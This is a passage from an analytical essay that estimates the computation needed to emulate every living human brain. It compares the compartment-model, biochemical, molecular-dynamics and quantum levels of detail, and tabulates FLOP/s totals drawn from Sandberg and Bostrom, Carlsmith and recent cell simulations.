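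The best-known evidence for detailed models comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes of a detailed compartment model of one pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, millisecond by millisecond, from its inputs. An accurate match took five to eight layers. When they removed the model's NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, one hidden layer was enough. So the difficulty seems to come mainly from activity in the dendrites.

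A seven-layer network of this kind needs very roughly 10 million operations per millisecond, because each layer processes a stretch of past activity. With one network for each of 86 billion neurons, the total is about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, close to the *Roadmap's* lower figure.

But this is a poor guide to the minimum computation needed. The network was imitating a compartment model, and a thousand Hodgkin–Huxley compartments need only 1.2 million operations per millisecond, about an eighth as many. The network's depth shows that a dendrite does something complicated by the standards of artificial neurons, but not that every part of the dendrite needs its own equations.

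Others argue that a few well-chosen compartments capture most of what matters. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review by Andreas Herz and colleagues, who concluded that such reduced models can perform most of the computations with a known biological role. They made a possible exception for some nonlinear processing in dendrites, which is the point in dispute. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing Carlsmith, say that two to five compartments are often enough to reproduce the interplay between dendrites and cell body. They add that highly detailed models might need hundreds.

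The reduced models are harder to use for emulation. A modeller can fit five compartments to a typical pyramidal neuron and check the result against recordings. An emulation needs the right five compartments for each of 86 billion neurons, and nobody will have recordings from most of them. Different combinations of channels can produce the same activity, so modellers can't work out a neuron's channel settings from its firing. Sandberg and Bostrom write that a model still needs fairly precise values for all of these settings to perform well. A full compartment model needs far more channel data, but it at least follows the neuron's scanned shape.

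One proposed way to find out how much detail a neuron model needs is to simulate a small network at the finest possible resolution, then simplify it until its behaviour changes noticeably. Until someone does this for a piece of cortex, a few compartments per neuron seems a reasonable guess for reproducing ordinary brain function, but a riskier one for preserving a particular person.

### Totals for humanity

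| Estimate | FLOP/s per brain | 8.3 billion people | 10.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hodgkin–Huxley compartment per neuron, without synapses | 1.0 × 10^17 | 8.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Five compartments per neuron, 10^14 synapses on a clock | 10^19 | 8.3 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| *Roadmap* level 5, read as "per ms" | 10^21 | 8.3 × 10^30 | 1.0 × 10^31 |
| *Roadmap* appendix, corrected | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^31 | 1.2 × 10^31 |
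| *Roadmap* level 5, as printed | 10^22 | 8.3 × 10^31 | 1.0 × 10^32 |
| Blue Gene run, scaled up | 2.7 × 10^20 to 6.2 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^30 to 5.2 × 10^31 | 2.8 × 10^30 to 6.4 × 10^31 |
| Fugaku run, scaled by synapses | 9.0 × 10^20 to 9.0 × 10^21 | 7.5 × 10^30 to 7.5 × 10^31 | 9.3 × 10^30 to 9.3 × 10^31 |

If emulation requires fully branched neurons, the total is about 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP/s, around a million times the better estimate for spiking neurons. If five compartments per neuron are enough, the total is about 10^29 FLOP/s, and event-driven synapses could bring that down to between 10^27 and 10^28. These totals mostly count arithmetic operations rather than the hardware capacity needed to perform them. At the 1.8% efficiency that the mouse simulation achieved on Fugaku, computers for fully branched neurons would need a combined capacity of about 5 × 10^32 to 5 × 10^33 FLOP/s.

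## Models of the chemistry and molecules inside cells

A detailed electrical model computes the voltage in each stretch of a neuron but treats its ion channels and synapses as fixed. In a living cell, chemistry keeps changing them. Enzymes switch channels on and off, synapses gain or lose receptors during learning, and the cell makes new proteins from its genes. Levels 6 to 10 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale add this chemistry in stages, and their estimates for one brain rise from 10^25 to 10^43 FLOP/s.

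Each of the five estimates multiplies the number of items the model tracks by the operations per item per step and by the steps per second.

| Level | What the model tracks | Items | Operations per item | Steps per second | FLOP/s per brain | 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Metabolome | 100 small molecules in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^34 |
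| 7. Proteome | 1,000 proteins and small molecules in each | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^35 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 1,000 proteins in each, with 10 states | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 8.3 × 10^36 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 1,000 proteins and small molecules in each, with 100 states or locations | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 8.3 × 10^39 |
| 10. Single molecules | every molecule | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 8.3 × 10^52 |

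For the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion people, each total is 24% higher, so the range runs from 10^35 to 10^53 FLOP/s.

### Equations for concentrations

At levels 6 to 8 the model doesn't follow individual molecules. It stores the concentration of each substance in each compartment and uses reaction equations to update it. Under the law of mass action, two substances with concentrations a and b react at a rate

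> rate = k × a × b

where k is a constant for that reaction. Many reactions in cells need an enzyme, which can handle only so many molecules at a time. For those, modellers often use the Michaelis–Menten equation,

> rate = V × s / (K + s)

Here s is the concentration of the substance the enzyme works on, V is the enzyme's maximum rate, and K is the value of s at which the enzyme runs at half that rate. When s is nine times K, the enzyme runs at 90% of its maximum.

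The Michaelis–Menten equation takes three operations, and updating the two concentrations takes about three more. A substance that takes part in a few reactions might therefore need 10 or 20 operations per step. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000, the same number they give for the electrical equations of a whole compartment, and they don't explain why a single concentration should need as many. Methods that stay accurate when some reactions run much faster than others need more computation per step but can use longer steps.

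The number of compartments may be too high as well. At level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 compartments with ten variables each, which makes 10^16 variables. At level 6, they assume 10^16 compartments. They seem to have copied the level 5 number of variables by mistake, though they may have deliberately switched to smaller compartments. If it was a mistake, the estimates for levels 6 to 9 are all ten times too high.

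Other inputs are probably too low. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates of 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules in human metabolism, but their level 6 includes only 100. For proteins, they mention a database of about 3,000 with some connection to synapses, and calculate that at most 35,000 kinds are directly involved in signalling between and inside neurons. Tracking all 35,000 in every compartment would raise the level 7 estimate from 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP/s, though most compartments probably contain far fewer kinds.

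The fixed time step wastes much more computation. Gene expression, in which a cell makes proteins from its genes, changes over minutes to hours. At 10^4 steps a second, a program would recalculate each protein's level 36 million times an hour. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that gene expression doesn't need such short steps, but their estimate for level 7 uses them for every protein. Updating the proteins ten times a second would reduce the estimate to 10^23. Some reactions at a synapse take less than a millisecond, so a real program would need both fast and slow updates.

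Level 8 distinguishes between forms of the same protein. Many proteins behave differently after an enzyme attaches a phosphate group to them or after they bind to other proteins. Ten states per protein is a low assumption, because a protein with ten places where a phosphate group can attach has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the number of combinations could become so large that a model would have to store each protein molecule separately.

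That would limit the growth. If proteins are as densely packed in the brain as in the small bacterium described below, the brain contains about 3 × 10^21 of them. Updating each one 10^4 times a second, at 1,000 operations per update, would take 3 × 10^28 FLOP/s, only 30 times the estimate for level 8.

Very small spaces cause a different problem, because they contain so few molecules that random fluctuations matter. A dendritic spine might have a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres. At a typical resting concentration of 100 nanomoles per litre, it contains about six free calcium ions on average, but at any moment the number might easily be three or ten. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work by Upinder Bhalla on chemical networks that can settle into either of two stable states, which is one way a synapse might store information. In volumes below about one cubic micrometre, random fluctuations make these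 networks unstable. A model of a spine may therefore have to simulate reactions as random events, each with its own probability, instead of calculating a smooth rate.

### A simulated bacterium

Level 9 adds each molecule's position within its compartment and shortens the time step to a microsecond. Diffusion is a likely reason for the short step, since a small protein diffusing through a cell at 10 square micrometres per second takes about a microsecond to move 8 nanometres.

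Biologists have modelled a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A at about this level of detail. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute created it by removing genes from a natural bacterium until only 493 remained. Its cells are spheres 400 to 500 nanometres across. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated its whole life cycle of about 100 minutes, including growth, DNA copying and division.

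The same group explained the basic method in a 2022 paper by Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*. The model uses reaction equations for the small molecules of metabolism and represents larger molecules individually, including more than 77,000 proteins and 503 ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. It divides the cell into small cubes, and at each step a molecule may move to a neighbouring cube or react with another molecule in its own. The 2022 version had 7,765 kinds of molecule and intermediate product and just over 7,200 reactions, or about one reaction per kind, which also suggests that 1,000 operations per substance is too many.

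*Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* gives the width of the cubes as 8 nanometres. A brain of 1.4 litres would contain 2.7 × 10^21 of them, close to the 10^21 items that Sandberg and Bostrom assume for level 9.

The 2026 simulations ran on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. According to QCB (2026), the university's centre for quantitative cell biology, 50 runs used 15,000 GPU-hours. Each run took four to six days on two GPUs. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, gives the length of the simulated cycle as 105 minutes, so the computing cost was

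> 15,000 GPU-hours / (50 runs × 105 minutes) = 2.9 GPU-hours per simulated minute

The 2022 version needed only 0.4 GPU-hours per simulated minute, since a single V100 simulated 20 minutes in eight hours. But those runs stopped before the cell began to grow or copy its DNA. Yates reports that DNA copying nearly doubled the computing time in the newer model until the team moved that part of the simulation to a separate GPU.

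Running one bacterium in real time would take about 170 GPUs, at 2.9 GPU-hours per simulated minute. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* identifies the GPUs as Nvidia A100s, which each have a peak of 19.5 TFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so together they could perform up to 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is more than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the abilities of a human brain, even though the bacterium is one of the simplest living cells.

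A 1.4-litre brain has the volume of 4.2 × 10^16 cells with a diameter of 400 nanometres. Scaling up by volume gives

> 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 4.2 × 10^16 = 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP/s

Using a diameter of 500 nanometres and the shortest runs, of four days, reduces the estimate to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP/s per person. The total for all living humans would be between 4 × 10^41 and 1.2 × 10^42 FLOP/s.

This is 50 to 140 times the estimate for level 9. Much of the difference could come from counting the GPUs' peak capacity rather than the capacity the program used. If the program used 1% of the peak, as CerebroSim did with its processors, emulating one brain would take roughly 10^30 FLOP/s, the same as Sandberg and Bostrom's figure. Nobody has reported what percentage it used.

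Scaling by volume is also crude. A bacterium with 452 kinds of protein has simpler chemistry than a neuron, which would make the estimate too low. But most neurons in an adult never divide or copy their DNA, and a fifth of the brain's volume is fluid outside the cells, which would make it too high.

Sandberg and Bostrom call level 10 "stochastic behaviour of single molecules". The bacterium model already follows single proteins and lets them react at random, but it scales to 10^32 FLOP/s instead of level 10's 10^43 because it doesn't track each water molecule or calculate the forces between atoms. Yates notes that the model averages over the motion of individual molecules. The simulated cells still completed their cycle within two minutes of the real time, on average.

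### Following every atom

The 10^43 estimate assumes a different method, molecular dynamics. It treats every atom as a small ball, calculates the force on it from the atoms around it, and moves it according to Newton's laws:

> new velocity = velocity + (force / mass) × step
>
> new position = position + new velocity × step

The forces come from a force field, a set of formulas and tables based partly on quantum chemistry. *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications (2025)* explains that calculating these forces takes most of the computation, and that users measure speed in nanoseconds of simulated time per day. Each time step has to be about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) long because the bond between hydrogen and oxygen vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds.

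Sandberg and Bostrom use femtosecond steps, which suit atoms, but multiply them by the number of molecules. A 1.4 kg brain is mostly water, and 18 grams of water contain 6 × 10^23 molecules of three atoms each. The brain therefore has about

> 1,400 / 18 × 6 × 10^23 × 3 = 1.4 × 10^26 atoms

or 14 times the number in their estimate.

A thousand operations per atom is probably also too few. In water, each atom has about 420 others within a nanometre, or 210 pairs per atom if each pair is counted once. If the force between two atoms takes 50 operations to calculate, each atom needs about 10^4 operations per step, not including forces from further away. With both corrections, level 10 requires 1.4 × 10^45 FLOP/s, more than a hundred times the printed figure.

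An ordinary force field might not be enough, because it usually fixes in advance which atoms are bonded. It can model a protein folding or moving, but not an enzyme breaking a bond, and much of the chemistry at levels 6 to 8 consists of such reactions.

Machine-learned force fields can model reactions. Kabylda, Brünig and colleagues (2026), in *SO3LR Tauri*, trained a neural network on 148 million molecular structures with forces and energies from quantum-chemistry calculations. On one AMD MI355X GPU, the fastest version takes 0.69 microseconds per atom per step and the largest takes 3.2. For a system of 50,000 atoms and steps of one femtosecond, that means 0.54 to 2.5 nanoseconds of simulated time a day. The GPU's peak is about 1.57 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers, so the fastest version uses

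> 0.69 × 10^−6 seconds × 1.57 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 1.1 × 10^8 FLOP per atom per step

The largest uses 5 × 10^8. Both are upper limits on the arithmetic, since they assume that the GPU runs at its peak.

Calculating the forces directly from quantum chemistry takes far more computation. InsideHPC's *Exascale* (2024) describes a simulation of a protein fragment with 1,496 atoms that took 3.4 seconds per step on 1,024 nodes of Perlmutter, an American supercomputer. Each node has four A100 GPUs, each with a peak of 9.7 TFLOP/s for the 64-bit arithmetic that quantum chemistry usually needs. At that peak rate, this works out to 9 × 10^13 FLOP per atom per step.

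The table scales these computing requirements to 1.4 × 10^26 atoms and 10^15 steps a second, except in the first row, which uses Sandberg and Bostrom's own inputs.

| Method | FLOP per item per step | FLOP/s per brain | 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 10 | 10^3 | 10^43 | 8.3 × 10^52 |
| Ordinary force field, rough count | 10^4 | 1.4 × 10^45 | 1.2 × 10^55 |
| Machine-learned force field, at peak | 1.1 × 10^8 to 5.0 × 10^8 | 1.5 × 10^49 to 7.0 × 10^49 | 1.3 × 10^59 to 5.8 × 10^59 |
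| Quantum chemistry, at peak | 9 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^55 | 10^65 |

The estimate of 10^53 for humanity is thus low for a model that follows every atom. A coarser version of molecular dynamics would take less computing power. The Martini force field replaces up to four heavy atoms, and the hydrogens attached to them, with a single bead. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) reports that it runs about a thousand times faster than a model of every atom. But it also has fixed bonds, and can't show a protein changing its fold.

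Even with enough processors, molecular dynamics couldn't run in real time on any computer like today's. Each step depends on the one before, so adding processors helps only until communication between them takes most of the time. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS (2025)* reports tests of a widely used program on the world's largest supercomputers. With enough nodes, two of the three force fields reached about 1,000 steps a second whatever the size of the problem, and the third, which allows bonds to break, never exceeded 100. At 1,000 steps a second, the 10^15 steps in one second of brain activity would take about 32,000 years.

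Light travels only 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond. To exchange new positions at every femtosecond step in real time, the processors for neighbouring atoms would have to be closer together than that, because the arithmetic also takes time. Levels 5 to 9 require machines that are too big to build now. At level 10, the speed of light also limits the layout of a real-time machine.

The largest simulations are far smaller than a brain. OLCF, the centre in Tennessee that runs the Frontier supercomputer, reports a simulation of 155 billion water molecules, or 466 billion atoms. *Trillion-atom molecular dynamics simulations with ab initio accuracy* (Suo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has since reported one of a trillion atoms. A brain has 140 trillion times as many. A trillion atoms of water would fill a cube about two micrometres across, small enough to fit easily inside the cell body of a neuron.

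These simulations also cover very short times. *Biomolecular interactions modulate macromolecular structure and dynamics* describes a 2016 model of the inside of a bacterium, with 103 million atoms in a box 100 nanometres wide. The model ran for 20 nanoseconds of simulated time, which is 1/50,000 of the length of a spike.

Stevens and colleagues built a Martini model of an entire JCVI-syn3A cell, with 561 million beads representing more than six billion atoms. Running it was difficult because the usual software had trouble with such a large system. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a 2026 model of the same bacterium with half the diameter, and so an eighth of the volume, to make the computation more manageable.

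### Counting proteins and microtubules

Two older estimates use a simpler method. They assume that some kind of molecule is the brain's basic computing element, then multiply the number of those molecules by their operating speed. Sandberg and Bostrom list both estimates in an appendix.

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2002 that the brain has many more computing elements than neurons, perhaps as many as 10^17 protein molecules. He put the brain's total computation at 10^23 FLOP/s, which implies a million operations per second for each protein. At that rate, emulating 8.3 billion people would take 8.3 × 10^32 FLOP/s.

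There are probably far more proteins than Thagard assumed. Scaling up the 77,000 in the minimal bacterium by volume gives the 3 × 10^21 mentioned above, about 30,000 times his number. At a million operations a second each, that many proteins would raise his estimate to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s, near Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 8. This agreement is little evidence that either estimate is right, since neither the million operations nor the inputs for level 8 come from measurements of what proteins compute.

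In 2006, the physicist Jack Tuszynski based an estimate on microtubules. These are hollow tubes, built from pairs of proteins, that stiffen a cell and serve as tracks for transporting material. Tuszynski treated each pair as a bit that can switch every nanosecond. Assuming 10^19 bytes per brain, he arrived at 10^28 FLOP/s per brain, which comes to 8.3 × 10^37 FLOP/s for everyone alive.

Sandberg and Bostrom object that if structures inside a neuron could compute so much, an animal would hardly need a large brain, especially since neurons use a lot of energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. Erasing 10^28 bits a second at body temperature would release at least 30 megawatts of heat, while the brain runs on 20 watts. Microtubules could stay within 20 watts only if nearly all their switching erased no information, and nobody has shown that cells compute this way.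 Microtubules also occur in cells throughout the body, including many that have nothing to do with thinking.

### The quantum level

The *Roadmap* gives only a question mark for the FLOP/s needed at its last level, quantum interactions within and between molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom do list about 10^26 atoms, or some smaller number of molecules that carry quantum states, and 10^13 to 10^20 steps per second.

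Quantum systems are hard to simulate because they can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. To describe n parts that can each be in two states, an ordinary computer may have to store 2^n numbers. Fifty parts need about 10^15 numbers, and 300 need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Because each added part doubles the size of the calculation, we can't estimate the computing power by multiplying items by operations and steps, as we did at the other levels.

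Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate this with microtubules. They estimate that a brain has 10^16 and suppose that each holds one quantum bit (qubit). A classical computer would then need on the order of 2^(10^16) numbers. The density, length and volume they give imply only about 4 × 10^11 microtubules, but a calculation of that size would also be impossible. Even if the superpositions extended only within single neurons, each neuron would have about 130,000 qubits by their count and need on the order of 2^130,000 numbers, a figure with more than 39,000 digits.

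A quantum computer could avoid this growth because its own parts can be in superposition. Its capacity wouldn't be measured in FLOP/s, so there would still be no per-person figure to multiply by the population. Scanning might be a worse obstacle because measuring a quantum state generally disturbs it. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect this would be the main barrier to emulation at the quantum level.

The problem arises only if the brain relies on superpositions that spread across many molecules. Ordinary chemistry also depends on quantum mechanics, but approximate methods can handle it without exponential growth. OLCF's *Game changing quantum chemistry calculations push new boundaries of exascale Frontier* (2024) reports simulating more than two million electrons at over 10^18 calculations a second. The estimate of 10^55 FLOP/s per brain in the table above assumes that simulating ordinary chemistry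 is enough.

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have argued that the brain uses large superpositions, which Hameroff looks for in microtubules. A superposition decoheres, or turns into an ordinary mixture of alternatives, when its surroundings interact with it, and the water molecules and ions in a cell constantly collide with everything. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions of microtubules and of the ions that carry a spike would last between 10^−20 and 10^−13 seconds. Even the longest of these times is about ten orders of magnitude shorter than the timescale of neural activity, so the superposition would disappear long before it could affect a spike.

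Hameroff, Tuszynski and Scott Hagan replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. Using their own assumptions, they calculated that a superposition would last 10 to 100 microseconds, and suggested that ordered water and layers of ions around the microtubules might protect it for longer. Luiz Pinguelli Rosa and Jean Faber also defended the possibility in 2004.

These replies show that the calculation depends on which state is supposed to be in superposition, but they don't provide evidence that brains contain such states. A hundred microseconds is only a tenth of the length of a spike, and the longer times depend on shielding that would have to work in a warm, crowded cell. Sandberg and Bostrom cite two reviews from 2006 that found no sign of quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry, and nothing about the brain that seems to need them. They consider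 it very unlikely that emulation needs quantum computation, which seems right.

### How much chemistry an emulation needs

The case for including some chemistry is much stronger. Chemical processes inside neurons run on timescales from less than a millisecond to weeks, and long-term learning requires changes in gene expression. Neuromodulators can shift a whole network from one pattern of firing to another. An electrical model with fixed ion channels would miss these effects, so an emulation based on it would gradually become less accurate over months and years.

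Small chemical events can also have large effects. Some genes and signalling chains in synapses depend on so few molecules that a single random reaction can determine whether they switch on. Sandberg and Bostrom mention experiments in which stimulating one neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so an event in one cell can sometimes affect behaviour.

A model doesn't necessarily have to track every molecule. If an event in a real synapse is random, drawing a random number with the right odds is as faithful as simulating the collisions that caused the event. Whether a model can leave out such details depends on whether they average out, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom, but they have no such shortcut for a turbulent fluid, because small swirls keep affecting large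 ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level, but nobody has established which level.

A fairly simple model of each synapse may be enough. About 200 chemical species take part in changing a synapse's strength, but Sriram Ajay and Upinder Bhalla suggested in a 2006 review that many of them may be parallel ways of doing a few basic jobs, such as starting a change and maintaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom think a few variables per synapse probably cover most of what experimenters have observed.

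Even a model that included all 200 species wouldn't need as much computation as level 6. With 10 operations per species and 10^4 steps a second, the range for synapses is

> 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 200 species × 10 operations × 10^4 steps = 2 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s

Simulating the chemistry of learning for 8.3 billion people would take 1.7 × 10^31 to 1.7 × 10^32 FLOP/s, about as much as the electrical equations for fully branched neurons. Adding this chemistry might therefore only double or triple the level 5 estimate, rather than multiply it by a thousand. The chemistry estimate leaves out gene expression, which is slow enough to add little, and any chemistry away from synapses.

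Simulating atoms requires much less biological knowledge than modelling reactions. Physicists understand the forces between atoms well, whereas a modeller who writes reaction equations has to know which reactions matter and how fast they go. That is hard even for the minimal bacterium, because biologists don't know the function of about a fifth of its protein-coding genes. Someone with unlimited computing power and a perfect scan could simulate the atoms without first working out the reactions and their rates.

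No scan is likely to record the exact position of every molecule, and an emulation probably wouldn't benefit from that detail. Molecules in water change neighbours within trillionths of a second, so their exact positions can't hold a memory for long. Some people have also recovered their memories and personalities after nearly drowning in cold water, when their brain activity had stopped for a time. Memory and personality must therefore depend on structures that survive such an interruption, such as the wiring of the brain and the proteins at its synapses. A model can represent those structures without tracking the water molecules around them.

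## Which assumptions produce the spread

Estimates so far of the computing power needed to emulate everyone alive in 2026 range from 10^23 to 10^55 FLOP/s. The table lists the main ones. Most count arithmetic operations, so real machines would need a higher peak capacity, about 100 times higher for today's brain simulations. The bacterium row already uses peak capacity.

| Level | Estimate | FLOP/s per brain | 8.3 billion people | 10.3 billion people |
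|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | Carlsmith's full range | 10^13 to 10^17 | 8.3 × 10^22 to 8.3 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^23 to 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 4 | Simple learning, synapses updated when spikes arrive | 10^15 to 10^16 | 8.3 × 10^24 to 8.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 4 | Sandberg and Bostrom, as printed | 10^18 | 8.3 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 |
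| 4 | Sandberg and Bostrom, as multiplied | 10^19 | 8.3 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Five compartments per neuron | 10^19 | 8.3 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| 5 | Fugaku run, scaled by synapses | 9.0 × 10^20 to 9.0 × 10^21 | 7.5 × 10^30 to 7.5 × 10^31 | 9.3 × 10^30 to 9.3 × 10^31 |
| 5 | Sandberg and Bostrom, both readings | 10^21 to 10^22 | 8.3 × 10^30 to 8.3 × 10^31 | 1.0 × 10^31 to 1.0 × 10^32 |
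| 6. Metabolome | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^34 | 1.0 × 10^35 |
| 7. Proteome | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^35 | 1.0 × 10^36 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^27 | 8.3 × 10^36 | 1.0 × 10^37 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^30 | 8.3 × 10^39 | 1.0 × 10^40 |
| 9 | Simulated bacterium, scaled by volume | 5 × 10^31 to 1.4 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^41 to 1.2 × 10^42 | 5 × 10^41 to 1.4 × 10^42 |
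| 10. Single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^43 | 8.3 × 10^52 | 1.0 × 10^53 |
| 10 | Every atom, ordinary force field | 1.4 × 10^45 | 1.2 × 10^55 | 1.4 × 10^55 |

The totals that follow from Kurzweil's 2001 figure and from Bostrom's range both fall inside Carlsmith's range for spiking neurons.

### Parts, operations and updates

Each of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates multiplies three numbers, so the gap between a network of spiking neurons and a model of single molecules splits into three factors:

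> level 4: 10^15 connections × 10 operations × 10^3 updates per second = 10^19 FLOP/s
>
> level 10: 10^25 molecules × 10^3 operations × 10^15 updates per second = 10^43 FLOP/s

The molecular model has 10^10 times as many parts, performs 100 times as many operations per update, and updates each part 10^12 times as often. Together these make 24 orders of magnitude, and the time step accounts for half of them. (The printed figure of 10^18 for level 4 would make the gap 25 orders, but the extra one comes from the slip in multiplication.)

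The gap is very uneven from level to level. The next table gives the orders of magnitude that each step adds.

| Step | Number of parts | Operations per update | Updates per second | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 to 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Level 5 to 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Level 6 to 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Level 7 to 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Level 8 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Level 9 to 10 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
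| Level 4 to 10 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 24 |

More than half of the spread lies between levels 9 and 10, where the time step shrinks from a microsecond to a femtosecond. Ruling out level 10 would narrow the spread by 13 orders of magnitude.

The time step matters much less between levels 4 and 6, adding only one of the six orders of magnitude that separate them. Extra operations add two, and extra parts add the other three because level 6 tracks 100 substances in each of ten times as many compartments. The three orders for extra parts may be an overestimate, since the tenfold rise in compartments looks like a copying mistake.

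The number of parts and the time step aren't independent. A molecule takes a quarter as long to diffuse half as far, so if the cubes in a diffusion model are half as wide, each time step can last only a quarter as long. There are also eight times as many cubes, so the computation rises 32-fold. Making the cubes ten times narrower raises it 100,000-fold.

If the computer updates synapses only when spikes arrive, the level 4 estimate falls from 10^19 to 10^16, and the gap to level 10 grows to 27 orders of magnitude. The number of updates per second then accounts for 15 of those orders.

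Level of detail matters just as much for small brains. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* estimates that a fruit fly's brain needs 10^9 FLOP/s if the model covers only network-level processing, and 1.2 × 10^15 if it uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. This gap of six orders of magnitude is probably too wide, because the higher figure is the lower one multiplied by the 1.2 million FLOP/s that a single Hodgkin–Huxley neuron needs, and multiplying one rate by another doesn't give a rate. One Hodgkin–Huxley compartment for each of the fly's 140,000 neurons would need 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and one for each of its roughly 50 million synapses would need 6 × 10^13. The choice of neuron model would then change the estimate by two to five orders of magnitude.

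### The smaller factors

The remaining inputs have much less effect.

| Input | Plausible range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 8.3 to 10.3 billion | 0.1 |
| Neurons per brain | 61 to 99 billion | 0.2 |
| Synapses per brain | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1 |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 to 2 | 1.3 |
| Numerical precision | 8 to 32 bits | 0.6 |

The firing rate has much effect on the total only if spikes trigger the updates.

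Numerical precision affects how much hardware each operation needs, but not the number of operations. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones reduces memory and data traffic by a factor of four, and usually reduces circuitry by more. Synapses might need even less precision. Carlsmith cites work by Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli suggesting that some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths.

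If every input in the table were at the wrong end of its range in the same direction, the total error would be three orders of magnitude (neurons aren't counted separately because the synapse count already includes them). Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is more likely to be less than two orders of magnitude.

Differences in synapse counts and firing rates also explain most of the disagreement among older estimates. Those that count spikes arriving at synapses run from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith points out that they share the same basic approach, so if it is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

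### Why a larger population doesn't reduce the uncertainty

Some errors in the per-brain estimate do cancel when the total covers billions of people. Suppose a typical brain needs m FLOP/s, and each person's brain differs from that by some fraction d. For N people,

> total = N × m × (1 + average of d)

If people's computing needs vary independently, the random error in their average is the variation between individuals divided by about 91,000, the square root of the world population. Carlsmith cites a range of 10 to 50% for how much neuron counts vary within a species. Even if computing needs varied by 50% from person to person, the total would typically be off by only about five parts in a million.

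An error in m applies to every brain, so it doesn't average out across the population. If leaving out dendrites makes the estimate for one person a thousand times too low, the total is a thousand times too low as well. The total is therefore as uncertain, in orders of magnitude, as the estimate for one brain.

Summing over more people doesn't shrink the errors in biological averages. The average number of neurons comes from counts of a handful of brains, and its accuracy depends on how many brains researchers have counted.

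The same problem affects estimates of how many digital minds a stock of computers could run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, while *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15. For the same hardware, the second figure yields ten times as many minds. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* presents its figure as a deliberately rough yardstick, because the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer".

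Averaging the possible answers is also misleading when uncertainty is this large. Someone who gives 10^16 FLOP/s a 99% chance and 10^25 a 1% chance gets an average of 10^23, ten million times the figure they think is almost certainly right. A median or a separate total for each level is more informative.

### What the workshop participants thought

At the 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants on how much detail an emulation would need. Most favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Another two thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9, though mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5.

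Fiala, who had proposed the original list of levels, thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture the differences between individual brains. Other participants thought it would need at least level 5. Fiala expected that a full account of ion channels, chemical signals inside cells, changing proteins and unreliable synapses would need level 6 or finer.

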